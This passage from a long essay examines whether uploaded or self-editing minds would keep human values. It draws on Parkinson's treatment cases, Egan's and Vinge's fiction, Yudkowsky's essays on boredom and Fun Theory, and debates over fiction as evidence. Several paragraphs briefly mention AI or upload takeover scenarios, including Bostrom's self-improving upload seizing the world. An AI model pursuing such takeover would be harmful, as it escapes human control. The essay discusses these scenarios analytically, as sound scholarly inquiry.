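Other studies found much higher rates, partly because they counted different things. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* reports rates of 26.5 to 29.3 per cent at different points in a two-year study. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45 per cent of patients had at least one such behaviour. Binge eating was the most common, at 23.2 per cent, while 4.2 per cent gambled pathologically. Most of the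 behaviours were more common in people taking agonists than in people who had stopped, which suggests that they often fade after people stop taking the drug.

These figures are good evidence that a drug can change a person's drives. The fourth premise needs further evidence, because a patient who gambles and hates it still judges the gambling by the old values, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The evidence for this premise is mixed. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, a review from March 2026, reports that many patients don't regard their symptoms as a problem, and that their accounts often differ from those of their families. But it adds that patients also hide such behaviour out of shame, which means that those patients haven't come to approve of it.

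*Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, published a month later, found no systematic difference between the ratings that patients and their caregivers gave. On one questionnaire, the patients reported somewhat more trouble than their caregivers. Only five patients scored above the threshold for a disorder on the study's other main questionnaire, so the study provides little evidence about severe cases. A patient may also report accurately how much he gambles while thinking that he has every right to. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that these drugs generally leave people unaware of what has happened to them.

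In the PRISM survey, 9.4 per cent of patients took their Parkinson's medicines compulsively. These medicines can cause compulsions, so some patients may be in a loop like the one Clark described, in which each dose strengthens the wish for the next. The survey did not establish whether these patients approved of that wish, and addicts often disapprove of their own cravings.

Deep brain stimulation can alter a patient's judgment more directly. Surgeons place electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement, and a battery under the skin supplies the current. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review from 2024, lists mania among the most common psychiatric disorders that follow, along with depression, psychosis and anxiety. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) recorded one case of elevated mood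 on video in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*.

In 2004, the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported the case of a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Stimulation allowed him to move again, but it also made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Drugs did not control the mania. When his doctors reduced the stimulation, his judgment returned, but he was confined to bed. He could either live in a nursing home without the mania or keep his mobility and live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors asked him to decide while the stimulator was off, when they considered him competent, and he chose the stimulation and the hospital.

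This supports the fourth premise, since the current changed how he judged his own conduct as well as what he wanted to do. It also shows that a person can knowingly accept such a change. Gandhi refuses his pill because it would serve nothing he cares about, but this man cared a great deal about being able to move, and gave up his sound judgment for it. His case is not drift, however, because he agreed to the outcome before the change.

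The doctors had something close to Bailey's judge, because they could turn off the stimulator, return the man to his earlier state of mind and ask him. Unlike a stored copy, he had already lived through the mania and knew what he was choosing. His alternatives were also very poor, so his answer doesn't show that he thought well of the manic life. He might have given the same answer with the stimulator on, but the doctors would have had much less reason to rely on it.

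## What transhumanist readers wrote about these stories

When the Extropians discussed pleasure machines and stored copies in the late 1990s, they argued from feedback loops, cults and engineering, and named none of these stories. Some of them had read Vinge or Egan, but the same worry can appear in a novel and on a mailing list without having passed from one to the other. Texts in which a transhumanist names a story are better evidence of influence. A writer's report that the story changed their mind is strong evidence. Using a scene to make an argument is weaker evidence, because the writer may already have held the view, and a recommendation is hardly evidence at all.

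### Two readers of Vinge

Wei Dai, who took part in the Extropians' list and designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, gives the clearest account of a novel changing a transhumanist's mind. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, he recalls reading Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) as a first-year computer science student and becoming worried that AI would eventually take over. He assumed that cleverer and harder-working people would deal with the central problem, so he took no AI courses and went into applied cryptography instead, hoping to reduce the danger by making computer networks more secure.

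Dai wrote this decades later, and people often make the story of how they chose a career neater than it was. But he did publish a free library of cryptographic software in 1995, and he says the risk from AI was one of his motives. The novel's villain, the Blight, is a superhuman machine that was never a person. Dai learned from it to fear AI, but that doesn't mean he doubted that an upload would keep its human values.

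Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, credited Vinge with an equally large change in his life. He had grown up with the non-fiction book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, and had dreamed of uploading himself, building his own planet and walking through his favourite fantasy worlds. Then he borrowed the collection that contains *True Names* from a library. On page 47 he read that human history would reach a kind of singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down". He immediately thought that Vinge was right, and his next thought was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

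Yudkowsky's account mentions neither Pollack nor Erythrina, and the sentence that affected him seems to come from Vinge's commentary on his own stories. The book did not make Yudkowsky doubt that the future would go well. At first he was sure that minds far beyond ours would be ethical and would therefore upgrade him. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for spare atoms. He gave simple efficiency as the reason and cited no story for it. This doubt was about what greater minds would do to humans, not what a human would want after becoming one.

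### Yudkowsky and the table legs

Yudkowsky argued at length from a scene by Egan in which Peer makes table legs. He first used it in January 2002 in *Singularity Fun Theory*, where he asked whether an immortal would have to remove its own capacity for boredom, and gave the example of someone who has fun carving table legs for a thousand years. Peer's vocations last only decades, so Yudkowsky was probably writing from memory.

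He called this one of the "classical transhumanist anxieties", which suggests that others shared it by then, though he didn't name them. Most of the ideas he credited to others came from outside fiction. He took his vocabulary for blind repetition from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and his term for minds that can see and change everything in themselves from Bostrom. The worry that emotions lose their charm once people can control them came from Goertzel.

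Yudkowsky returned to the scene in his December 2008 essay *Complex Novelty*, which opens with a long quotation from it. Egan was his favourite science fiction author and *Permutation City* his favourite of Egan's books, but he found this passage "utterly horrifying". He wrote that if the future held nothing better, he might not be able to bring himself to try for it. He invited readers to treat his series of essays on Fun Theory, his account of what would make a very long life worth living, as a reply to Egan.

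Yudkowsky had two objections to Peer's life. The first was that making table legs is not a worthy use of a human-level mind. He argued that anyone willing to rewrite himself to enjoy it might as well enjoy noughts and crosses, or lie on a pillow as a limbless blob having endless orgasms. The second was that Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he didn't know from the 162,328 before it. Yudkowsky could imagine carving one if he could learn something from it, but he thought a mind that changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time".

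He then took Peer's descent from mathematics to carpentry as a sign that Peer had used up everything better, and tried to show that this need not happen. He used the example of a Rubik's Cube. Somebody who has never seen one can learn a good deal from solving it, including the idea of a sequence of moves that changes a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, but they will learn less from a second cube. Learning therefore uses up fun, and a cleverer mind uses it up faster. But a chimpanzee can't learn those lessons at all, and a person who has learned them is ready for harder mathematics. As a mind grows, some problems become too easy to be interesting, while others that were impossible become solvable.

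Yudkowsky guessed that the second effect is much larger. If *N* measures the size of a mind, the number of problems it can represent grows as 2ᴺ. He suggested that even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as *N*², there would still be far more than anyone could get through.

Yudkowsky's claim depends on the supply of lessons growing faster than the rate at which the mind learns them. Suppose that a mind of size 100 has 100², or 10,000, lessons within its reach, and learns 100 of them a year. If it stays the same size, it runs out after a century. If it grows by one unit a year and learns in proportion to its size, it gains 201 lessons in the first year and learns only about 100, so its stock of unlearned lessons keeps growing. But if the supply is only proportional to size, at 100 lessons per unit, growth adds 100 lessons a year while the mind learns 100, then 101, then 102, and after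 about 140 years it has learned everything. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees makes it plausible that the supply grows fast enough, but doesn't prove it.

Yudkowsky also offered the Busy Beaver problem as an analogy. The problem is to find the longest time that a very simple computer with *N* internal states can run and still eventually stop. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states it is 47,176,870, which was a conjecture when he wrote and which mathematicians have since proved. No single program can work out the answer for every *N*, so each new size may require an idea that the earlier ones didn't supply. Yudkowsky called this suggestive but not conclusive, and conceded that someone might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger computers.

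One commenter argued that if people could copy insights directly between brains, an insight would count as a discovery only if it was new to everybody. A whole civilisation would then share one supply of discoveries, and only one person could make each of them. The commenter also couldn't see why solving another irrelevant mathematics problem was better than turning another table leg.

Another reader thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the novel, because Peer's exoself picks his vocations at random and the table legs happened to come after mathematics. The choice is indeed random, and the passage Yudkowsky quoted mentions this. Peer also tells Kate that a growing mind need never run out of new things, which is Yudkowsky's own conclusion. The two disagree about whether Peer's contentment makes his life a good one, and the arguments about cubes and computers don't address that.

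### Which drives to leave alone

*Complex Novelty* doesn't list the drives that a mind should leave unedited, but Yudkowsky had begun such a list in 2002, when he divided possible edits into those he found philosophically acceptable and those he didn't. He thought a mind that can observe its own basic operations could reasonably stop itself from finding them dull, just as the visual cortex isn't bored by signals from the eye. It could also remove a fear of snakes once snakes were no longer dangerous. He saw no harm in removing the feeling that an emotion is fake because one could switch it off. That edit would have helped Mark in "Reasons to Be Cheerful", who knows that even his grief is a choice.

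Yudkowsky wouldn't accept a mind that stopped noticing repetition, or one that stimulated its own pleasure centre. He was uneasy about a subtler case, from the television series *The X-Files*. A player enters a simulation as Scully, knowing that her partner Mulder is a puppet run by an AI, and adjusts her feelings so that she is as desperate to save him as if he were real. Yudkowsky thought this might "cross the line between emotional reengineering and self-delusion". His objection, that Scully's feelings would no longer fit what she knew, is more precise than horror at the table legs.

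In his January 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thought that losing any one of them would lose "most of the expected value of the Future", but admitted that making such a short list was a fool's errand because human nature is so complicated.

The essay divides activities by level. Nobody needs to be bored by low-level activities like breathing or cell division, which have to repeat so that more interesting things can happen. Nobody should get bored with changing their beliefs in response to evidence or with valuing conscious beings either, because these high-level habits are stable but leave room for a huge variety of thoughts and actions. Yudkowsky thought a mind should look for novelty between these levels, in the things people spend their days on. By this rule, Peer may keep his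 love for Kate fixed for seven thousand years, but he should get bored with making table legs.

Yudkowsky used the example of a conscious chess computer to illustrate the danger of applying boredom at the wrong level. The computer enjoys every game until it gains access to its own program and sees that it has been running the same code for every move. He admitted a small fear that understanding intelligence would affect him the same way, though he didn't expect it to. He said that a mind able to edit itself could quite reasonably exempt such insights from boredom. His position therefore allows some editing of drives, as long as the mind keeps its interest in new things at the middle level.

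Yudkowsky argued that evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but that they now value novelty and exploration for their own sake. He disagreed with the view that boredom is a drive, like an appetite for cake, that a mind can drop without loss.

Yudkowsky supported this by imagining a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would research better methods until the research yielded little, then use the best one it had found over and over, without ever needing to feel bored. If he is right, a mind that deletes its boredom can't rely on intelligence to bring it back, and Peer's intelligence never brought his boredom back.

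The first commenter, whom others called Robin (probably Robin Hanson), asked whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring, instead of the human concept". He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they do want a new car or a promotion, they want the status and don't expect to learn anything. Another commenter replied that even these people's lives vary more than they seem to from a distance, and that they would find real repetition unbearable.

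Yudkowsky needs that reply to be true, because he was describing a quality that the whole future should preserve. If the objection is right, his rule would protect one kind of person's tastes. A third reader compared people who can play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with those who always need the newest *Final Fantasy*. The second group would use far more energy pursuing ever greater complexity, and the reader asked whether that division was fair. Yudkowsky explains well what he would lose by editing away his boredom, but he gives little evidence about what the *Mario Kart* players would lose.

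### Readers who took Peer's side

Several people who commented on *Complex Novelty* defended Peer. One argued that if he has wired himself to find ultimate satisfaction in table legs, then he has it, and Yudkowsky's alternative is no more meaningful. The commenter's only reservation was that someone living this way does nothing to protect himself against threats, and Peer is indeed helpless when the city stops growing.

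Others thought Yudkowsky had underestimated carpentry, since a craftsman might pursue perfection in table legs forever without reaching it. One reader knew a mathematics professor who had made a great many archery bows and still enjoyed it. These are good defences of woodwork, but they work poorly for Peer, who can't get tired of his lathe until the exoself allows it. The professor continues because he likes making bows, and would presumably stop if he no longer did.

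The most devoted of these readers named himself after Peer, wrote a wiki page comparing Peer's philosophy with his own, and once dreamed that he was Peer. He read Peer as believing that an experience has no value if somebody has already had an identical one, and that a mind with endless time should therefore switch at random among everything that could be enjoyable, eventually covering it all. The reader disagreed about repetition, because he thought a pleasure is still real the second time. But he found the rest of Peer's outlook close to his own, including the plan to become a population.

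This reader took his name from the novel, which makes him better evidence of its influence than most of its critics are, but it reassured him, while it horrified Yudkowsky. A scene can show readers what is at stake in editing a mind's drives, but their existing values largely determine whether they see it as a warning.

### Admirers from the 1990s onwards

Egan's fiction mostly prompted admiration on the Extropians' list. In November 1997 the Australian writer Damien Broderick was surprised that another member had only just found "Learning to Be Me", Egan's story about a small computer in the head, called the jewel, that learns to imitate the brain and later takes over from it. Broderick had supposed that the jewel was "by now one of the standard tropes in the uploading biz", though he noted that John Varley had written similar things twenty years earlier. The trope raises the question of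 whether the jewel is the same person as the brain, which a person can worry about without expecting the jewel to want anything different.

Broderick (2000) wrote in the message *what it's like to be uploaded* that anyone with a new model of the uploaded experience would have to "tussle with" Egan's versions, naming *Permutation City* and *Diaspora*. He was treating the novels as prior work that a theorist has to answer, but he didn't say what in them needed answering. He also gave no view in the message on whether an upload's values would last.

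Sandberg's (1997) review, *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, begins with "WOW!!!" He admired the book's physics so much that he went back to his old notes on topology. He noticed that the characters remain "pretty human in many ways" even though they rewrite parts of their minds, copy themselves and merge, and he explained that a novel needs characters readers can identify with. He mentioned that some citizens withdraw from the physical world, but he didn't mention Inoshiro's outlook and expressed no fear that real uploads might also withdraw.

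Sandberg also kept an online guide for other transhumanists, the Transhuman Page's *Transhumanist Reading*. It recommends five of Egan's books for their treatment of identity, ethics, uploading and "modification of the mind", and calls Vinge a favourite of many transhumanists. It also includes dark stories by Charles Stross and one of Sandberg's own, which he describes as a small nanotechnology nightmare. *Blood Music* appears only as a title in a list of another website's reviews. No 1990s message discussing Bear's novel or Peer has been found, although a large archive may still contain one.

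*True Names* had a wider readership, but its admirers wrote about subjects other than value drift. According to Wired, many veterans of the early internet credited the novella with shaping their ideas about privacy and anonymity. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, his 2024 obituary tribute, More recalls reading it in 1987, the year before he co-founded *Extropy*. He praises it as probably the first plausible portrayal of cyberspace and approvingly quotes a remark about its treatment of privacy and openness. He doesn't mention Erythrina's kernel or ask what she might become.

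More's tribute also reprints part of an interview that his wife, Natasha Vita-More, conducted with Vinge in 1997. She asked whether people should try to prevent the Singularity and what would happen to creativity. Vinge replied to the second question that early posthumans would probably still have emotions, though more complicated ones, "perhaps spread across distributed identities". He had tried in his stories to imagine emotions that superhumans have and humans lack. He also suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no bigger than ours, with the rest working unconsciously, as much of our own thinking does. Vinge's answers come close to the question of whether human motives would survive, but neither he nor Vita-More asks it in the published extract.

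Egan's novels also brought in new people. *Diminishing degrees of separation*, a list message from 2001, describes a friend who loved *Permutation City* and went on to *Diaspora*, which "naturally" led the writer to tell her about the Extropians. In *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, a forum discussion begun by Rynn (2018), members of Orion's Arm, a shared fictional universe, counted the novel among the universe's early influences. They admired Egan's gleisners and bridgers and considered borrowing them.

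People who now work on the dangers of AI can be just as enthusiastic about these stories. In Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares*, Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named *A Fire Upon the Deep* as probably one of his favourite books. Unlike Dai, he did not say that it had made him worry about AI. He also complained that recent popular media were too cynical.

### Other sources of the same doubts

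Transhumanists could have reached the same doubts from sources other than fiction. Parfit published his Russian nobleman example ten years before *Permutation City*, Moravec made his remark about the rocket stage in an interview, and both Vinge and Yudkowsky drew on evolution. The Observer (1995) listed science fiction as one of the Extropians' sources, along with comic books, Nietzsche, Friedrich Hayek's economics, complexity theory, cryonics and nanotechnology.

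These sources are hard to separate in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). One danger he considered was a take-over by a transcending upload, a single uploaded person who improves their own mind so quickly that nobody else can catch up. The scenario recalls Erythrina, but Hanson and others had been discussing uploads as a practical possibility for years, and in his abstract Bostrom attributes the new dangers to accelerating technology, especially nanotechnology and machine intelligence. The danger doesn't require value drift either, because an upload could take over the world to get something it had always wanted. Bostrom also wanted academic respectability, which gave him a reason not to cite a novel even if one had influenced him.

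The stories most clearly influenced what transhumanists argued about. Yudkowsky was still trying to answer the example of Peer seven years after he first used it, and his answer led him to say which drives a mind should keep. There is much less reason to think the stories convinced anyone that uploads would lose their human values. When Yudkowsky made that case against den Otter in 1999, he relied on an engineering argument. His essays on Peer came later, and they are hopeful because in them he tries to show that nobody has to end up like Peer.

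This judgment depends on incomplete records. The Extropians' list began in 1991, but the public archive starts only around 1996. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, a member, explained that the list had once admitted only paying members and forbidden them to pass messages on, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky compared the loss of five years of messages to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

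Egan published *Quarantine* and *Permutation City* during those five years. If either novel changed a member's mind when it was new, the message describing that change is probably lost. *Diaspora* came out just after the gap, which may be why Sandberg's delighted review of it survives but the first reactions to Peer, a character in *Permutation City*, do not.

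## Whether a novel can be evidence about future minds

A reader who found Peer frightening in 1994 still needed a reason to think we can learn anything about real uploads from a fictional carpenter. Whether such a reason exists depends on how the reader uses the story.

### Forecasts and thought experiments

Someone who reads *Permutation City* as a forecast concludes that uploads will probably rewrite themselves as Peer does. Reading it as a thought experiment leads to a more modest conclusion, for example that a mind could be perfectly content with a life hardly anyone would choose, or that people who look forward to uploading are making an assumption they haven't noticed.

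A thought experiment is enough to challenge a claim that allows no exceptions. Suppose a transhumanist holds that a change can't have wronged anyone who is later glad of it. Nick's loyalty in *Quarantine* is a counterexample even if nobody could ever build a loyalty mod, because the claim is about what being glad proves. Another such claim is that a series of approved edits can't lead to a result the original mind would have refused. Peer is a counterexample to that, but science fiction isn't needed here, since the vegetarian who ends up ordering a steak is one too.

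Other doubts are about how often something will happen. Uploads might usually lose interest in the physical world, as many of Konishi's citizens do, or their values might drift within years instead of millennia. A story can support these doubts only if it is evidence about how things really turn out. In 1999, den Otter and Yudkowsky had a dispute of this kind about how likely an upload was to change beyond recognition.

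### How a vivid story misleads

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, argued against using stories as forecasts. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, says he coined the phrase in a 2003 talk. More than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They didn't believe that the films were true, but they would object that a clever machine had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though this were a historical case that someone had observed.

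Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel by Vinge as evidence. Somebody had argued that Vinge didn't expect links between brains and computers to increase intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that Tunç had never existed. He could say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might have nothing to do with Vinge's own forecast.

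Egan could decide what the exoself would do to Peer, but doctors had to find out what the current would do to the Dutch patient who ran up debts while his stimulator was on. It is easy to miss this difference and cite Peer as if he were also an observed case.

Stories also leave out probabilities. Yudkowsky wrote a parody that includes them, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. A novelist has to choose one. Each added detail makes a scene more convincing but the story less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent details that are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 per cent.

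The details of a novel are usually very unlikely to come true. Yudkowsky explained this using bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures, 98 bits reduce them to four, and two more identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find the few possibilities worth considering, and somebody who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step. Yudkowsky thought the worst damage was that readers let the author's imagination replace their own. A reader who worries about Peer's lathe may never think of ways to lose one's values that Egan didn't write about.

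Several writers of the period imagined minds approving of changes they would once have refused, but their agreement counts for less as evidence because they weren't independent of each other. Egan told Farr in *Piffle interview* (1997) that popular science goes off in fashionable directions and "often drags a lot of SF writers with it", and that it had sometimes misled him too. In 2009 he told another interviewer, David Conyers, that Bear's *Blood Music* had rekindled his love of science fiction when he had almost given up on it. If Bear and Egan agree about something, Egan may have got it from Bear, or both may have got it from the same magazines.

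### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

Plots need trouble, so a novelist would find little to write about in an upload who went back to her old job and still loved her sister a century later, even if most uploads turned out that way. Egan told Marisa O'Keeffe in 1998 that much science fiction was biased towards "alarmist possibilities and disaster scenarios". He didn't want anyone to ban transplants from animals because of a bestseller in which pig viruses kill everybody.

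Novels also need characters whom readers can understand. *Roundtable on Greg Egan* (Burnham and Raven, 2012) discusses the complaint that Egan's posthumans aren't alien enough. Raven replied that if they were any stranger, people would complain that they couldn't relate to them, and even fewer would read the books. The critic Russell Letson added that Egan's viewpoint characters are necessarily those who have stayed recognisable, and that readers only glimpse the others through them. *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan* (Letson, 2010), a review of *Zendegi*, calls Egan's posthumans "engaging, sympathetic, and understandable". A forecaster should be suspicious of these qualities, even though they are high praise for a novelist.

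Sandberg made a similar point about *Diaspora*, and Campbell had rejected Vinge's story because of the same difficulty. Egan told Blackford in a 2009 *Aurealis* interview that we might struggle to relate at all to most people's experience in the future, but that there was "not much point writing a novel based on that premise".

Novels need trouble and familiar characters, so the minds in them are more dangerous and more like us than real ones would be. We can't assume that these biases cancel out. Together they favour stories about minds that have changed enough to cause trouble but not so much that readers can't follow them.

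Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, and novelists write one novel for every two in which minds change moderately, but only one for every twenty in which minds hardly change or become unrecognisable. If minds hardly change in 600 futures, change moderately in 300 and become unrecognisable in 100, there will be 30, 150 and 5 novels about them. If minds instead hardly change in 100 futures and become unrecognisable in 600, there will be 5, 150 and 30. In both cases about 81 per cent of the novels are about moderate change, although it happens in only 30 per cent of the futures. To tell the two cases apart, a reader would have to know about the few novels at each extreme and how novelists choose their subjects. Real novels are even weaker evidence, because novelists have no actual futures to choose from.

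The citizens of *Diaspora* still flirt and quarrel after hundreds of thousands of subjective years. This is very weak evidence that real posthuman minds would, because Egan needed characters readers could bear. The misery of so many Copies in *Permutation City* is equally weak evidence that uploads would be miserable. Such biases do much less harm to a thought experiment, which needs only one good case, but they limit which cases people think of.

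### Carroll's defence of invented cases

*The Wheel of Virtue* (2002), by the philosopher Noël Carroll, defends literature against the charge that it can't teach us anything because its events are invented and it offers no arguments.

1. Philosophers often reason from invented cases, as Parfit did with his Russian nobleman.
2. They don't offer such a case as a report of something that happened. It leads people to apply concepts they already have to a situation they hadn't considered, and so to notice what their beliefs imply.
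3. Many novels, plays and films do the same.
4. Anyone who accepts the philosophers' cases therefore can't reject the literary ones just because somebody made them up.

One of Carroll's examples is *The Third Man*, which he sets against a remark by the novelist E. M. Forster. Forster hoped that if he ever had to choose between betraying his country and betraying his friend, he would have the guts to betray his country. In the film, a man learns that his old friend has been selling diluted penicillin, which has killed and maimed children, and he helps the police catch him. Viewers who think he is right have found an exception to Forster's principle, and the exception counts even though the characters are fictional.

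Carroll also observed that novelists often create characters who have the same virtue to different degrees, so that readers understand it better by comparing them. *Permutation City* does something similar with self-editing. Peer changes nearly everything about himself, Riemann keeps his guilt but makes himself confident for an evening, and Maria changes nothing. A reader who thought of self-editing as one kind of act has to work out why Riemann's drinks cabinet seems harmless and Peer's lathe doesn't. That comparison is useful even if no one ever uploads a human mind.

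Carroll's defence works less well where a novel's details influence the reader's judgment. A novelist adds many details to make readers care, while a philosopher can describe a case in a paragraph and leave out whatever doesn't matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who credited the idea to Hofstadter, recommended "turning the knobs" on a thought experiment, changing its details to see whether the conclusion still seems right.

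Egan told Conyers that he had wondered for a few years how to write about somebody who can choose exactly what makes him happy, before he saw that it would be "far more vivid and poignant" if the man had first lost the ability to be happy. Without the tumour and the eighteen years of misery, readers would feel less for Mark in "Reasons to Be Cheerful", but he would have the same difficulty in choosing what to enjoy. Peer's case depends more on its details. If he were still proving theorems instead of making table legs when Kate's message arrived, many readers would be much less horrified, so some of their horror must be about the table legs and not about self-editing.

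Readers also have to check whether a conclusion depends on a false premise. *Quarantine* assumes that conscious observers make one of many quantum possibilities real, an idea that Egan told Conyers he had never believed. If that idea is false, Laura's talent is impossible. But Lui's argument about the true Ensemble would still work, because it needs only a fixed loyalty and some doubt about what that loyalty is to.

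### What Egan said he was doing

Egan told Conyers that he was almost never trying to map out the future, and was sure things wouldn't happen as anyone had written them. He told O'Keeffe that he could claim only to be "musing out loud while I try to think something through". He hoped some readers would remember an issue and think it through for themselves a few years earlier than they would have otherwise, though he called this a tiny effect. Letson (2008), in *Locus Magazine's Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan*, likewise wrote of the "thought-experimental possibilities" of Egan's posthuman conditions.

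In 1998 Greg Egan told Carlos Pavón that he had tried to be honest in *Diaspora* about what the future was likely to hold. He thought nobody could seriously expect people who live as software, and can reshape themselves as they like, to "spend century after century just imitating us". He also told Blackford that his basic ideas about how software people could manipulate themselves seemed "logically unavoidable".

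These are forecasts, but much narrower than the plots of the novels. Egan expected that software minds could and would edit themselves, but he didn't claim that they would end up like Peer or Inoshiro. The drift argument also starts from the ability to self-edit, and a reader can judge whether software would have it without relying on Egan.

Egan's general expectations were fairly hopeful. He told Conyers that he hated the word "transhuman" because it suggests alien and incomprehensible beings. He preferred to stress the continuity between people of different eras, who have mostly wanted to live with less violence, poverty and disease, to learn about the world and to give their descendants better lives. It therefore misrepresents him to cite him as predicting that uploads will lose all human values.

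Egan does expect writers to think their premises through. In *No Intelligence Required* (2015), he criticised the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system called Samantha. He asked why Samantha would be interested in sex chat, since as far as the audience knows, nobody designed her to be a sex worker or made her by uploading a human brain. A story can have a good explanation of where a character's motives came from and still be wrong about the future. But if the writer has never considered the question, the story can't show what would follow from its premise, and is of little use even as a thought experiment.

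### Egan and his transhumanist admirers

In 2008 Egan joined a debate on the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford's blog about whether people should call themselves transhumanists. Blackford (2009) recalls in *On the baggage of transhumanism* that Egan found the label "a useful filter to identify crackpots", though he allowed that this might be unfair to a tiny proportion of the people who used it. Prominent transhumanists replied at length, and similar arguments broke out elsewhere, including on the Extropians' list. Blackford's worldview was close to Egan's, but he was willing to defend the basic idea of transhumanism.

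In the *Aurealis* interview, Egan objected that many transhumanists seemed to believe anything they wanted was possible, practical and perhaps imminent, as long as it didn't obviously break the laws of physics or logic. One had emailed him to say that people who failed to hasten uploading would have the blood of everyone who died before it on their hands. Egan was in favour of universal immortality too, but he thought that if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the upheaval might make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park".

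Egan also dismissed the view that an AI was overwhelmingly likely to rewrite itself until it was effectively omnipotent. He said the idea had led to enjoyable science fiction by Vinge and others, but that its believers were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light". This is close to the charge of generalising from fiction that Yudkowsky had made two years earlier, but Egan directed it at people who shared Yudkowsky's views.

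Egan put some of these people into *Zendegi* (2010), a novel set mostly in Iran. Nate Caplan, who runs a blog called Overpowering Falsehood, introduces himself to the scientist Nasim Golestani by telling her that his IQ is 160, and offers her half a million dollars to make him the first person she uploads. *Greg Egan's 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists* reproduces a passage in which Nasim wonders how to reach someone whose view of the world comes from "tenth-rate science fiction". The novel's Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project persuades a billionaire that it will create a being of godlike powers, and fifteen years later is still promising to do so within five years.

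A LessWrong post, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, identifies Caplan's blog as Overcoming Bias, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had set up, and links the project to Yudkowsky's ideas. The post quotes a review that called the satire feeble because Egan was too nice and not good enough at mimicry. It also points out that Yudkowsky was one of Egan's greatest admirers and had written that *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity". This is consistent with his warning against treating fiction as evidence, because a novel can give someone a new idea to examine without being evidence that the idea is true.

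In the main plot of *Zendegi*, Egan is more sympathetic to his targets' concerns than the satire suggests. Martin, a dying journalist, asks Nasim to make a software version of him to help raise his young son. She builds it from brain scans, but when Martin tests it by pretending to be the boy, it overreacts and upsets him. After his death, she concludes that nobody should create such a fragment of a person. The copy may differ from Martin because the scans missed too much of him, since nobody has edited it and it has had no time to drift. This is another way a copy might fail to keep a person's values, and many of the people Egan was mocking would have shared Nasim's worry.

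Egan returned to the subject in the 2024 story "Death and the Gorgon". A charity called Optimized Giving, a parody of effective altruists who focus on the distant future, runs a lottery in which terminally ill people can win cryonic suspension. A sheriff discovers that the winners have been committing murders in exchange for their prizes.

*Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the movement deserves satire but complains that Egan dismisses its ideas without arguing against them. Egan's story calls them stale clichés from old science fiction, and the reply observes that an idea isn't false because science fiction authors have written about it. This is a good answer to Egan, and the converse of Yudkowsky's warning. The reply also notes that the citizens of *Diaspora* could surely have used their speed to destroy the fleshers in a war, so Egan's own fiction makes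 it plausible that artificial minds could be dangerous.

When someone remarked on Twitter that it was funny how much the LessWrong crowd liked his books, Egan replied that some of them still liked the "early, funny ones" that "predate the cult". *Greg Egan's Home Page* lists several new stories from 2025 and 2026, but Egan doesn't appear to have publicly said anything more about transhumanists or uploading in those years.

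### Whether the author's intention limits what readers may infer

An author has no observations of the future to report, so a novel read as a forecast is evidence only through the author's judgment. The author's beliefs therefore matter a great deal. If Egan chose a detail because it was poignant, or used a physical theory he never believed, readers cannot infer from it what he expected. If he was sincerely making a prediction, its value as evidence still depends on his reasons for making it.

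The author's intention matters much less to a thought experiment. Peer is joking about contemplating the numbers one by one, but his argument about repetition still works. Yudkowsky's objections to Peer's life would be just as strong if Egan said he considered that life ideal.

Readers need to consider Egan's intentions before they attribute a view to him. *But such a form as Grecian goldsmiths make* (2003), a blog discussion, calls Egan's fiction unpleasant to read because it takes *Diaspora* to assume that editing "redundant caveman thinking" out of human minds is good. The blogger was right that Egan's citizens often do this and that Egan mostly treats it as normal. But Egan also wrote Inoshiro's outlook, and O'Keeffe reminded Egan of an earlier interview in which he said he was trying to map both the dangers and the benefits of deep changes to the personality. The blogger may be right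 to fear such editing, but he can't infer from the novel that Egan saw no danger in it.

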